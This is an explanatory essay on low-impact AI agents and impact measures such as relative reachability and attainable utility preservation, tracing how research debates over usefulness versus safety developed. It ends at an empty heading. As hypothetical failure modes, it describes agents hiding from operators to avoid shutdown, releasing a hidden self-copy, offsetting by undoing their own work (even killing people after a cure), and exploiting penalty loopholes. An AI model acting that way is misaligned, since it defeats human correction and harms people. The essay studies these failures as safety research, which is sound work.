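# Whether low-impact AI agents can be useful enough, and why research on impact measures slowed

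## What is a low-impact agent?

A low-impact agent is an AI system that completes its task while changing little else that matters. AI safety researchers proposed such agents because designers can rarely write down everything they want, and a capable system pursuing an incomplete goal can do damage that nobody thought to rule out. Listing every possible harm in advance looks hopeless, so the designer penalizes the agent for large effects of any kind. This penalty requires an impact measure, a formula that scores how large the agent's effects are.

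In the usual example, a designer rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest route. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) observes that the robot will probably knock the vase over, because the reward doesn't account for vases and going around takes longer. The designer can subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. If the reward covers only one aspect of the room, the agent is indifferent to the rest and will damage any of it to deliver the box slightly faster.

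The broken vase is a side effect, a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. Breaking something is not a side effect when the task requires it. Krakovna (2019), a DeepMind researcher who did much of the work in this area, compared the vase with an omelette in the talk *Measuring side effects*. The robot can deliver the box without breaking the vase, but nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on all irreversible actions would protect the vase but also prevent the robot from making an omelette.

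### Origins

Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made the first concrete proposals. Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, imagined an AI with the goal of making up to a thousand paperclips and a penalty for making the world differ from one in which a random accident erased its code before it ran. He suggested comparing the two worlds on a huge list of quantities, from the GDP of every country to the number of lolcats people view each minute. He later developed the idea with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a paper dated 2015 but posted in 2017, gave several candidate formulas for impact. Between Armstrong's first post and the release of that paper, Amodei and colleagues included side effects in a list of five practical research problems for machine learning, and credited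 an earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents". Barnett (2019), in the survey *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, found very little published work in the five years after Armstrong's first post, and then a marked increase led by two papers, one from Krakovna's group and one from Alexander Turner's.

### The penalty

Most of this research concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number that the designer attaches to what happens at each step: 1 for delivering the box, say, and 0 otherwise. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in every situation it might meet, and training searches for the policy that earns the most over time. A low-impact agent goes through the same process with a different number to maximise:

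$$\text{total reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{measured impact}$$

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the penalty strength. At λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary one, and it becomes more cautious as λ rises. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) showed in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that most published proposals fit this form, and that anyone who uses it must choose a baseline, a deviation measure and a value for λ. The baseline is the state against which the agent's impact is measured. The deviation measure turns the gap between the actual state and the baseline into a number, and λ sets how heavily that number counts against the task reward.

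The weight of the penalty relative to the reward determines whether an agent will break eggs for an omelette but avoid breaking a vase in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explained that the penalty should outweigh the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large gain from making the omelette. Nothing in the formula identifies which effects the designer intended. It penalizes wanted and unwanted effects alike, so the agent breaks the eggs only because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty. A large wanted effect therefore needs a large reward.

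### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state, meaning the room as the robot found it. This works well when the agent is the only thing that moves. Otherwise, the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, so it has a reason to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and built a toy environment to demonstrate it, a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant on a grid. A dish moves along the belt towards a customer who will eat it. Once the sushi is eaten, the starting state cannot be restored, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt on the way to its own goal.

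The inaction baseline replaces the starting state with the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline creates a different problem. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the agent incurs a penalty for it at every step. Its best plan, known as offsetting, is to lift the vase off, collect the reward, then put the vase back and let it smash.

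*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove an agent's incentive to undo its own work. At each step, the agent compares taking an action with doing nothing for that step, starting from its current situation. If it rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, it is penalized only at the moment of the rescue, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. Doing nothing always has zero penalty. This baseline needs an extra mechanism to handle delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on a belt that will carry it to breakage, the vase is still intact one step later. To detect the coming breakage, the agent has to simulate both options forward, doing nothing after the first step in each, and compare the later outcomes.

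The stepwise baseline still handles some cases badly. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping on a day when the wind will blow in and knock over a vase. If the penalty is based on simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty, even though the owner wants the agent to undo this effect. They also point out that "doing nothing" is a terrible reference for an agent driving a car on a highway. Naiff and Goel (2023), in their review *Low-impact agency*, suggested that some short-term offsetting is healthy, and that the main danger is reversing changes made long ago, because other people may have since made decisions based on them.

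### Choosing a deviation measure

Once a baseline is chosen, the designer still has to decide how to measure how far the agent has moved the world from it. Counting physical differences works badly. Every action rearranges atoms, and Amodei and colleagues noted that a spinning fan can count as constant or constantly changing, depending on how the designer represents the room. Naiff and Goel recount an example in which an AI slightly unbalances the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison.

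Armstrong and Levinstein proposed tracking a very large number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, in the hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. Later researchers mostly stopped trying to describe the world and looked instead at what the agent could still do in it.

The simplest version of that approach penalizes the agent based on how many steps it would need to return to the baseline state. The reachability score is 1 if the agent is already in that state, lower the more steps it needs, and 0 if it can't return. The penalty is 1 minus this score. Any irreversible action therefore incurs the maximum penalty, so once an agent has broken one vase, breaking a hundred more adds nothing to the penalty.

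Krakovna and colleagues replaced this with relative reachability, which measures how much harder each possible state of the environment is to reach from the current state than it would have been from the baseline. The penalty is the average of this increase over all states, with states that are no harder to reach counted as zero. In their test case, a box blocks the agent's way, and the agent can push it down into a corner, which is the shorter route, or push it to the right. Both pushes are irreversible in a strict sense (the agent can push the box back from the right, but then ends up on the other side of it), so the simple measure treats them alike. Relative reachability penalizes the corner push more, because the box can't be moved out of the corner and every state with the box anywhere else becomes unreachable.

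### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), is based on goals rather than states. It uses Q-values. An action's Q-value for a given goal is the total reward the agent would collect if it took that action now and then pursued the goal as well as possible, with later reward usually counting slightly less. Setting off on a hike has a low Q-value if the goal is to reach the airport soon, and a higher one if the goal is fresh air. Attainable utility is the more general idea of how well the agent could achieve a goal from its current situation if it tried.

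The designer picks a set of auxiliary rewards, goals that the agent is not supposed to pursue and that serve only as gauges. The penalty for an action is the total change it makes to the readings:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

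Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action being considered, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. $R$ is the task reward, $R_1$ to $R_n$ are the auxiliary rewards, and $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the Q-value of action $a$ for auxiliary reward $R_i$. $R_{\text{AUP}}$ is the reward the agent maximises, and λ is zero or more. Scale is the sum of the auxiliary Q-values for doing nothing. Dividing by it turns the penalty into a fraction, so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten doesn't change the penalty.

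Turner and colleagues tested AUP on the same blocked corridor, with a crate instead of the box, a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal square, and λ = 0.67. They drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example below uses only three, with invented Q-values. One of these, goal B, mostly rewards states in which the crate is clear of the walls.

| | Do nothing | Push crate into corner | Push crate aside |
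|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, goal A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Q-value, goal B | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Q-value, goal C | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Penalty | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Penalty ÷ Scale (20) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Charge at λ = 0.67 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Reaching the goal is also penalized. The episode ends there, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, all three Q-values drop to zero, and the penalty equals the whole of Scale. This takes away 0.67 of the agent's reward and leaves 0.33. Ignoring the small penalties for ordinary steps, the corner route is worth about 0.33 − 0.20 = 0.13. Pushing the crate aside is worth about 0.29, even if it takes two more moves, because at the discount Turner and colleagues used, a two-step delay reduces the reward by less than one percent. The corner route would be better by under 0.01 without the penalty, but with it, pushing the crate aside is better by 0.16.

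With these numbers, the agent goes back to wedging the crate in the corner if λ is below roughly 0.03, and it does best by never moving if λ is above roughly 0.95. The size of the range between these thresholds depends on the Q-values, which are invented. In a different environment, the lower threshold could exceed the upper one, and then no λ would make the agent finish the task without wedging the crate.

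Goal C in the table deserves a second look. Pushing the crate aside makes C slightly *easier*, and the agent pays for that as well. Relative reachability charges only for losses, whereas AUP charges for change in either direction. Turner and colleagues' reason is correction by humans. Suppose the agent predicts that its operators will shut it down if it stands idle. Hiding somewhere in the factory would leave it better able to achieve nearly every goal than being off would, so a penalty on losses alone would let it hide for free. (Turner, commenting on Barnett's survey, later described the aim as an agent that does its job without gaining or losing power, where power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and suggested using the agent's own task as the gauge.)

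Apart from that choice, the two measures are similar. If AUP has one auxiliary reward per state, each equal to 1 for reaching that state, and counts only losses, it is roughly equivalent to relative reachability. Both are also value-agnostic, meaning that they use no information about what humans care about. The argument for why random goals could still protect a vase is that different goals depend on the same resources. Smashing a machine hinders every plan that needs it, very probably including the plan the designer should have specified but didn't.

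Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong. Armstrong and Levinstein added that the task reward must have an upper limit that is not too hard to approach, because otherwise a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact. Amodei and colleagues also suggested a limited impact budget as an alternative to a continuous penalty. The AUP formula is still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from it but adjusts λ while the system runs, whereas the original fixes λ in advance.

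### Two aims

People have wanted impact measures for quite different purposes, and whether a low-impact agent is useful enough depends on the purpose.

The modest aim of an impact penalty is to stop robots from breaking things. Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a game with many rounds, in which designers write a reward, watch the agent act on it, and fix what went wrong. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, the designers can correct the reward in the next round, but if it wrecks an expensive machine, no later correction will undo the damage. The penalty only has to keep early mistakes repairable. Amodei and colleagues argued for working at this level because, in their view, talk of superintelligent systems invites imprecise speculation.

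Armstrong and Levinstein had a far more ambitious aim. They worried that a very powerful AI with a simple goal might filter spam by shutting down the internet, or cure a patient's cancer by killing her and every cell in her body. They argued that if low impact worked, many goals like these would become safe even for such a powerful AI. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Low impact*, had the same kind of agent in mind, a general AI that carries out limited tasks. He used the Sorcerer's Apprentice as a warning that the agent should fill the cauldron without creating an army of self-copying broomsticks. Naiff and Goel describe the ambitious aim as avoiding existential catastrophe. They tie it to Yudkowsky's challenge of getting an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate and do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell is far beyond present technology, so the example at least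 describes an agent that is very capable and has very little impact.

An impact penalty is less of a problem for a warehouse robot than for a very powerful system. The robot can be useful without large effects, so its owner loses only some time to detours and perhaps an occasional unfinished job. The owner can also start with a high λ, watch how the robot behaves, and lower λ gradually. With a very powerful system, lowering λ too far even once could cause a catastrophe. The penalty also has to work on a planner that is much better than its designers at finding gaps in a formula. The most awkward problem is that the work people would want from such a system may inherently require a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein describe success as an AI that makes a few more paperclips or kills a few cancer cells, which is safe but doesn't cure cancer.

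Barnett's follow-up post, *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, divides the possible uses more finely. A penalty might restrain an AI that is still learning what humans value, make it safer to test models that nobody trusts yet, or limit the influence of an AI built for one specific task. The research might also help with deconfusion, by making the concept of impact clear enough to reason with, even if nobody ever deploys a penalty. Barnett thought the complaint that low-impact agents must be useful as well as safe was aimed mainly at the AI built for one task, since some researchers hoped that task would be important enough to give humanity more time.

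Armstrong and Levinstein anticipated the complaint. They named two challenges for their programme, defining low impact and making sure that the impact is not *too* low, and conceded that the restriction seems to rule out anything significant. They reasoned that people can often describe the one good effect they want much more precisely than all the bad ones they fear, so they proposed building in specific, deliberate loopholes.

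## Does an impact measure that blocks every catastrophe also block useful work?

When Turner proposed AUP in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Rohin Shah praised it, but his main criticism was that it wasn't clear an AUP agent could do anything useful. Shah, an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote a paper with Turner, wanted usefulness added to Turner's list of desired properties for an impact measure. He noted that a penalty fixed at 1.01 would satisfy every property on the list except that impact be a natural concept. In a similar example elsewhere, he supposed that the task can earn at most 1, doing nothing earns 0, and every policy except doing nothing carries a penalty of 2. Acting then scores at most -1, so the agent does nothing. It is as safe as an idle machine, and the measure uses no information about human values.

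In his comment on Turner's post, and again in March 2019, Shah made the more general claim that it is hard to satisfy three aims together: objectivity (the measure doesn't depend on human values), safety (it prevents any catastrophic outcome) and usefulness (the AI can still do useful things). Another critic, Wei Dai, pointed out that safety in this sense is a lower standard than safety for everyday use. Shah wrote that impact measures were clearly aimed at objectivity and safety, and that their designers usually had little to say about usefulness. He expected a strong trade-off. He also set a low bar for usefulness, which was that the AI could still do most of what people already used AI for when the measure alone ruled out every extinction scenario.

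Shah offered this as an expectation and never claimed to have proved it. Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises:

- A value-agnostic measure scores a plan by how much it changes, and the score carries no information about whether the change is good or bad.
- On any such score, some catastrophes come out no higher than a great deal of useful work.
- The agent has to avoid every plan that scores above some limit, whatever the plan is for.

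A limit low enough to exclude the lowest-scoring catastrophe then excludes the useful work as well. If $I(p)$ is the impact score of plan $p$, the agent can be both safe and useful only if

$$\min_{p\,\in\,\text{useful}} I(p) \;<\; \min_{p\,\in\,\text{catastrophic}} I(p)$$

and to do most of its work, it needs most useful plans to score below every catastrophe. A continuous penalty softens the limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh a high score. But the designer added the penalty because the reward might be wrong, so this is little comfort.

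Shah's example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. If people had valued human superiority at games very highly, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. Its physical effects could have been the same in that world as in this one, so a measure with no information about values must allow it in both worlds or forbid it in both.

### Irrelevant physical detail

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who hosts the podcast AXRP, argued that an ordinary useful computation, like a catastrophe, changes the world enormously if the world is described in full physical detail. A computer that does anything important gives off heat, which moves air molecules and changes later weather. Waiting for the program to finish also changes when people do things, and therefore which partners they meet and which children they have. Filan found it hard to see how an impact measure could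 work unless it described the world in nearly the same terms people use to judge how good the world is.

Suppose a room contains one vase and a million air molecules, and an impact measure counts how many of these objects are not where they would have been if the robot had stayed still. A robot that crosses the room carefully displaces essentially all the molecules and scores about 1,000,000. If it also smashes the vase, it scores about 1,000,001. The vase would make an even smaller relative difference in a real room, which has something like 10²⁷ molecules.

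Krakovna listed this problem first among her concerns about the usefulness of impact measures. At first she expected it to affect AUP with random auxiliary goals too. A random goal defined over complete physical states gives unrelated values to two states that differ only in the positions of air molecules. Nearly all differences between states are of this kind, so most random goals would in effect reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Breaking a vase would have very little effect on the agent's ability to reach those arrangements.

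One remedy is to make the agent's perception coarser, so that states differing only in the positions of single molecules look identical to it, as they do to people. The score stays value-agnostic but no longer includes the noise that makes useful work score as high as a catastrophe. Krakovna, who suggested this remedy, noted that people can't easily perceive a poisonous gas either, but the agent needs to notice it, so somebody has to decide which invisible things count. She thought this might mean that no impact measure can be both useful and truly value-agnostic.

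Lindner and colleagues raised two more problems with coarse perception. First, the environment remains just as sensitive to small disturbances, and some of their effects, such as changes in the weather, are visible even in coarse features. Second, an advanced system might predict better if it refined its own representation, and the designer would then no longer control how coarse it is. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because the measures require observable states, and these agents work in open-ended environments that nobody can observe completely.

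Another way to reduce the overlap is to measure what remains possible in the world instead of its exact state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reasoned that side effects matter because people may want something else done later in the same place. Nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. Their agent earns an extra reward for its ability to carry out an unknown future task. When the environment involves no chance, each possible task $i$ contributes

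$$V_i = \min\left(\gamma^{\,n},\ \gamma^{\,n'}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps to the task's goal from the agent's current state, $n'$ is the number of steps from the state that doing nothing would have produced, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Taking the smaller value means the agent gets no credit for making a task easier than it would have been by default. Without that cap, the agent would have a reason to take food from a person who is eating it, since some future task might involve the food.

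Measuring options helps because an agent can preserve them even though every action, including inaction, leads to a physically different world. The agent can't preserve reversibility in the strict sense, but it can preserve the option of having a vase on the table. But the 2020 method draws its future tasks uniformly from all possible goal states, and in a real room nearly all of those states would differ only in the arrangement of the air.

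Turner insisted that AUP escapes this problem because it doesn't compare states. He imagined a person facing two choices. One rotates a distant, unreachable shell of the universe by 180 degrees. The other ruins the planet except for what they need to survive. A measure based on reachable states gives the rotation the maximum impact score, because every state the person could have reached before is now out of reach. But the rotation hardly affects what the person can achieve, while ruining the planet affects it greatly. Turner thought that even crude auxiliary goals would give sensible results here. If the goal is to avoid yellow pixels in the agent's camera and someone paints a wall yellow, the agent can look at another part of the room, so its attainable utility barely changes.

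After long exchanges with Turner and Shah, Krakovna concluded that AUP avoids the problem only if the designer defines the penalty over the coarsest description of the world that still captures everything the true reward depends on. Suppose an auxiliary goal rewards having a vase in the room. If the designer refines the description to distinguish blue vases from green ones, this goal still assigns the same rewards. But a goal drawn at random over the finer description might reward only blue vases, and then the penalty changes. To choose the coarsest adequate description, the designer has to know something about the true reward.

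Turner later took a similar position. On AXRP, Filan suggested that side effects should concern the temperature and pressure of the air rather than the position of each molecule. Instead of either, Turner preferred auxiliary goals in the same format as the task reward, which probably already divides the world into objects. He agreed that, for modest uses, AUP needs some information about which kinds of variables human goals concern.

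Choosing the right variables isn't always enough, however. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns reward for its production rate, with a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Several reactions would make the product. The AI favours one that produces little waste by mass, even if most of that waste is toxic and another reaction would release only oxygen. Whatever the penalty's strength, the plant either stands idle or risks releasing poison. The same penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air as a by-product.

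### Butterfly effects

Armstrong and Levinstein imagined an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein didn't want to call the breakfast high-impact, since many minor events could have swung an election that close. But almost any action can have consequences like these. Krakovna gave the example that taking a different route to work may change which children people have, and wrote that, taken literally, this means no action is low-impact.

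If all these effects count, the penalty can fail in two opposite ways. Lindner and colleagues expected an agent in a chaotic environment to do nothing unless its designer made the penalty very weak, and a very weak penalty would allow real damage. Yudkowsky, in *Low impact*, was more worried that every action would incur the maximum penalty, so the penalty would not affect which action the agent chose. An agent that disturbs the weather whatever it does would then have no reason to avoid causing a hurricane that was useful to it. He feared that this failure would appear late. During training, the penalty might work because the agent had a simple model of cause and effect in which most actions don't affect most of the world. Once the agent learned that everything affects everything, the penalty would stop working, possibly when the agent was already too intelligent to shut down.

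The standard remedy is to count only the effects that the agent can predict. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's formulas does this by comparing probabilities:

$$R = \max_{w} \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

$X$ is the event that the AI is on, $\neg X$ is the event that it never came on, and $V_w$ is the list of values that the tracked variables take in world $w$. If the AI gives Alice a 50% chance of winning the election under both $X$ and $\neg X$, the election adds nothing to $R$, even if the breakfast decides who wins. As Krakovna observed, people judge responsibility in much the same way. They hold someone responsible for walking into a busy street and getting hit by a car, but not for walking past a building when a brick falls off it.

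This remedy again tries to reduce the overlap by giving ordinary work a low score, but it also creates an exemption the agent could exploit. Krakovna warned that the agent might cause butterfly effects deliberately, and Yudkowsky asked whether it would be acceptable to release environmental poisons so long as you don't know who gets hurt. Tracking a variable such as total deaths would catch the poison case, because the total is predictable even when the victims aren't. Harms that don't show up in any tracked variable would still go unpenalized.

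The easiest workaround Krakovna could see was to limit the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions, which would obviously make it less useful. Lindner and colleagues opposed such limits because an agent must predict consequences to avoid bad ones. They preferred to develop the probabilistic approach, which averages over all the disturbances that don't come from the agent, but in 2021 they knew of no working method for doing this.

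Yudkowsky described a further problem he called a stasis incentive. If disturbing the weather carries a large penalty, the agent can reduce its future penalties by first setting up a system to control the weather.

### The cancer cure and the open door

A measure that ignored air molecules and butterfly effects would still penalize the agent for succeeding. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI is told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The cure lowers the death rate, which counts as an impact, so the AI kills enough people to keep annual deaths at their previous level. This is the same offsetting problem as in the rescued vase example.

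An obvious fix is to exempt every consequence of completing the task, but Yudkowsky showed that this exempts too much. In his example, an AI paints every car pink. People will notice their pink cars, and nobody wants the AI to prevent that. But if the paint consists of self-replicating nanomachines, their spread is also a consequence of painting the cars. The obvious difference is that the first consequence is fine and the second is terrible, which is a value judgement. To avoid relying on one, Yudkowsky considered allowing the AI to cause only the typical consequences of its task. Most ways of painting a car lead people to notice, while few release replicators. He was not convinced, because if an AI shuts down a nuclear plant, the plant's owners want the AI to try to prevent any release of radioactivity, not to aim for the typical amount.

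The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset, but Krakovna and colleagues' example of the door and the wind shows a drawback. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so walking on to the shop adds no penalty. Closing the door departs from the default, and Turner pointed out on AXRP that AUP would then penalize the agent a second time, for restoring options that were about to disappear.

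The table compares this case with the cancer cure, assuming that the patient would have died without treatment. The inaction baseline adds one unit of penalty if the vase or the patient ends up differently than if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline, with an AUP-style penalty, adds one unit each time an action changes what will happen to the vase or the patient.

| | Door left open | Door closed in time | Patient cured | Patient cured, then killed |
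|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise baseline | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Each baseline handles only one of the two cases correctly. With the inaction baseline, the agent does best by closing the door, but also by killing the patient. With the stepwise baseline, it spares the patient but leaves the door open, and the wind breaks the vase. In both cases, one action changes what will happen by default and a later action changes it back. People want the later action in the door case but not in the patient case, and neither baseline includes that information.

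Krakovna and colleagues recommended the inaction baseline. They proposed rewarding the agent in every state where its task is complete, so that it would not undo the task afterward. Lindner and colleagues objected that a reward large enough to prevent this might also make the agent ignore other side effects of those states. They added that many tasks have no clear end point, and that an agent that keeps collecting reward has a reason to resist shutdown.

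Filan asked Turner about two other ways to separate the cases. The agent could offset what the wind does but not what people do, or it could undo the effects of its means, such as opening the door, but not the effects of its ends, such as the cure. Turner could imagine solutions to both that were good enough in practice, but he expected them to get messy and be vulnerable in edge cases. Lindner and colleagues outlined a formal version of the distinction between means and ends. Given a causal graph of the environment, the agent would not offset anything downstream of the goal but could offset the rest. But if the goal is a painted car, the spread of Yudkowsky's nanomachines might also be downstream of it, in which case the agent would not offset that either.

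Designers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it and penalizes only negative changes. Under that rule, closing the door would neither increase nor reduce the agent's penalty.

### Turner's challenge

Turner disputed the overlap more directly. He said anyone who believed in it should name a terrible outcome with low objective impact, and that he hadn't yet seen one. He also said nobody had named a goal that AUP couldn't pursue in a low-impact way. He thought AUP ruled out certain methods but not the goals themselves. On AlphaGo, he replied that a low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, for instance by switching it off. The example works only if a single defeat ruins everything, and he didn't think human goals were like that. He argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many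 different goals.

Critics suggested several catastrophes that AUP might not block. One was extreme suffering, including in computer simulations, where a single instance might matter enormously but require little physical change. Turner accepted that AUP does nothing about suffering inside an AI's own computations, but considered this a separate problem. In another scenario, the AI releases a hidden copy of itself onto the internet, and the copy spreads through the universe while keeping the original agent's impact score at zero. Turner answered that the copy would change the resources available to everyone else, which AUP would penalize. His critic replied that the copy would replace whatever it took.

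Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, raised the most damaging objection. He expected the world to go gradually wrong over months or years, as AI made it change faster and people lost track of what was happening. He wanted AI systems to help by negotiating agreements, improving institutions and building better-aligned AI. He asked in what sense the terrible outcomes had a higher objective impact than this intended work. Turner replied that a low-impact requirement would stop each agent from pushing the world very far in any direction, which should slow things down. That addresses the worry about speed, but it doesn't show that agents under such a limit could do the work Christiano wanted.

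Turner's challenge also tests only for safety. Shah's constant penalty would pass it, because an agent that never acts causes no catastrophe. Shah thought AUP blocked most interesting plans, including both the catastrophic and the useful ones. He expected that loosening it enough to permit interesting plans would permit catastrophes too. Turner later stopped treating his list of properties as the guide for this research, but he thought Shah's three aims were about right.

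### How much must the measure know about human values?

When a plan has a high impact score, the agent could consult people instead of dropping the plan. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could list the large effects of its plan for human operators to review, and Lindner and colleagues proposed treating a high score as a cue to ask the designer. Both proposals replace the fixed limit with human judgement about whether the effects are good or bad.

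Asking operators to check the agent's plans takes up their time. Christiano thought that an AI could learn to predict which changes people would find important, using size as a clue. If 1% of big changes are important, it could at least assign each big change a 1% probability of being important. Yudkowsky replied with an example in which ten checkers each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day. They would do 440 checks in total and miss a catastrophe ranked 1,000th on the list. The agent also has to recognize when to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained language-model agents that act through software tools, but none of the trained variants learned to ask about an ambiguous contact in tasks held back from training.

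Krakovna gave up objectivity instead. She wanted designing an impact measure to be easier than learning human values in general, and didn't think it mattered much in itself whether the measure was value-agnostic. Her evidence was a method Shah had helped develop, which infers what people care about from the state in which the AI finds the world. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it. The method needs no further human input, and Krakovna considered what it learns to be effectively an impact measure. She also suggested choosing auxiliary goals that reward a broad sample of the things people care about, and relying on generalization for the rest. A more recent idea is to supply information about effects separately for each tool, with whoever describes the tool deciding which effects are worth mentioning. *Small agents should know what their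 tools do* cites work arguing that this information belongs in the interface through which the agent calls the tool.

Turner later suggested, with low confidence, a different set of three aims, from which a designer might have to choose two: a large effect, no ontology, and few or no assumptions about values. An ontology here is a ready-made account of what things the world contains. He thought AUP as it stood could achieve good effects without an ontology or information about values, but only small ones. He could also see how an agent might achieve large positive effects while avoiding catastrophe, if its designers supplied an ontology but assumed little about human preferences. This is more hopeful than Shah's view because it leaves open the possibility of a large effect without much information about values.

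One researcher replied that no agent could tell acceptable failures from unacceptable ones without inferring human values. Turner thought people made this kind of claim too easily. He argued that building an AI that does only small things shouldn't require a full account of what is good, even if the first attempt at a definition seems to need such an account.

Vaniver, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, doubted that an impact measure could work with only a little information about values. He wanted to split the alignment problem into parts that researchers could solve separately, but didn't think impact measures were one. If he already had a solution to alignment, an impact measure would probably help him implement it, but working on the measure first brought him no closer to a solution. He had learned from studying relative reachability how much information about values a description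 of the world must contain before a statistical measure on states means anything. Filan suspected that getting this description right would need about as much human input as value learning, in which case designers could use value learning directly and do without the impact measure. He called this an impression more than a belief.

Krakovna's standard is the right test, and a measure can meet it in simple cases. If a room has 20 features that are each present or absent, the designer can say which ones matter with 20 yes-or-no answers, whereas a full ranking of outcomes may have to order more than a million combinations. Those answers are enough for the vase example, but the chemical plant, cancer cure and door examples also require the designer to say which changes are improvements. The useful work on Christiano's list would require that for almost everything the agent affected. Krakovna's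 answer is therefore most convincing for robots doing simple tasks in a room, and Filan's suspicion is most plausible for the more ambitious uses.

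## Can the penalty be set strong enough to be safe and weak enough to be useful?

Even if someone solves the problems in the previous section and produces a measure that scores catastrophes high and useful work low, the designer still has to choose λ, the strength of the penalty. Turner proposed starting with a penalty so strong that the agent stays idle, then weakening it step by step until the agent finds a plan that does the job well enough.

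Armstrong and Levinstein had already considered this procedure and thought it didn't look especially safe. The designer doesn't know the right value of λ, and so doesn't know how fast to change it. The agent might stay idle through a million small steps, and the next step might move λ past the whole safe range and into the dangerous one. The two also suspected that many tasks have no safe range. Turner gave a condition under which a safe range exists, and a lower bound on its width.

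### A budget or a price

The alternative to a penalty is a hard budget. Under a budget $B$, the agent picks the plan with the highest utility (its total score on the specified task) among those with an impact of at most $B$. Under a penalty, the agent subtracts λ from a plan's utility for each unit of impact. Turner divided impact by a number $R$ instead of multiplying it by λ, so λ = 1/R and a larger $R$ means a weaker penalty. The results below are all converted to λ.

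He illustrated the difference with chores. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, tending a garden pays $15 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. The pay represents utility and the hours represent impact. A person with a budget of one, two or three hours mows the lawn, and a person with four takes the newspaper route. Under a penalty, λ is what an hour of the person's time is worth. Above $20 they stay at home, between about $8.33 and $20 they mow, and below that they take the newspaper route. The route averages $11.25 an hour, but the threshold is lower because the route pays only $25 more than mowing for three more hours. They don't tend the garden at any λ, since mowing pays more for the same time.

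Turner proved that this pattern is general. As the penalty on impact weakens, each switch to a more impactful plan adds less utility per unit of extra impact than the switch before it. This was one of his reasons for preferring a penalty to a budget. A budget allows the agent to choose any catastrophic plan that fits within the limit, while a penalty allows it only if the plan's extra utility outweighs its extra impact, compared with a plan that is already fairly good. He also thought that penalties tend to postpone catastrophes until later in the weakening process, and that hard constraints are too rigid for general use. Krakovna preferred a penalty because it permits irreversible actions when the task is worth them, as in her omelette example.

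One reader objected that a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would get past any penalty, and that such a plan probably involves taking over the universe. Turner replied that utility in his setup is bounded between 0 and 1, so no plan can gain more than 1 in utility over doing nothing. If doing nothing has zero impact, then any plan with an impact above 1/λ, where λ is the penalty's weight, scores worse than doing nothing.

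### A worked example

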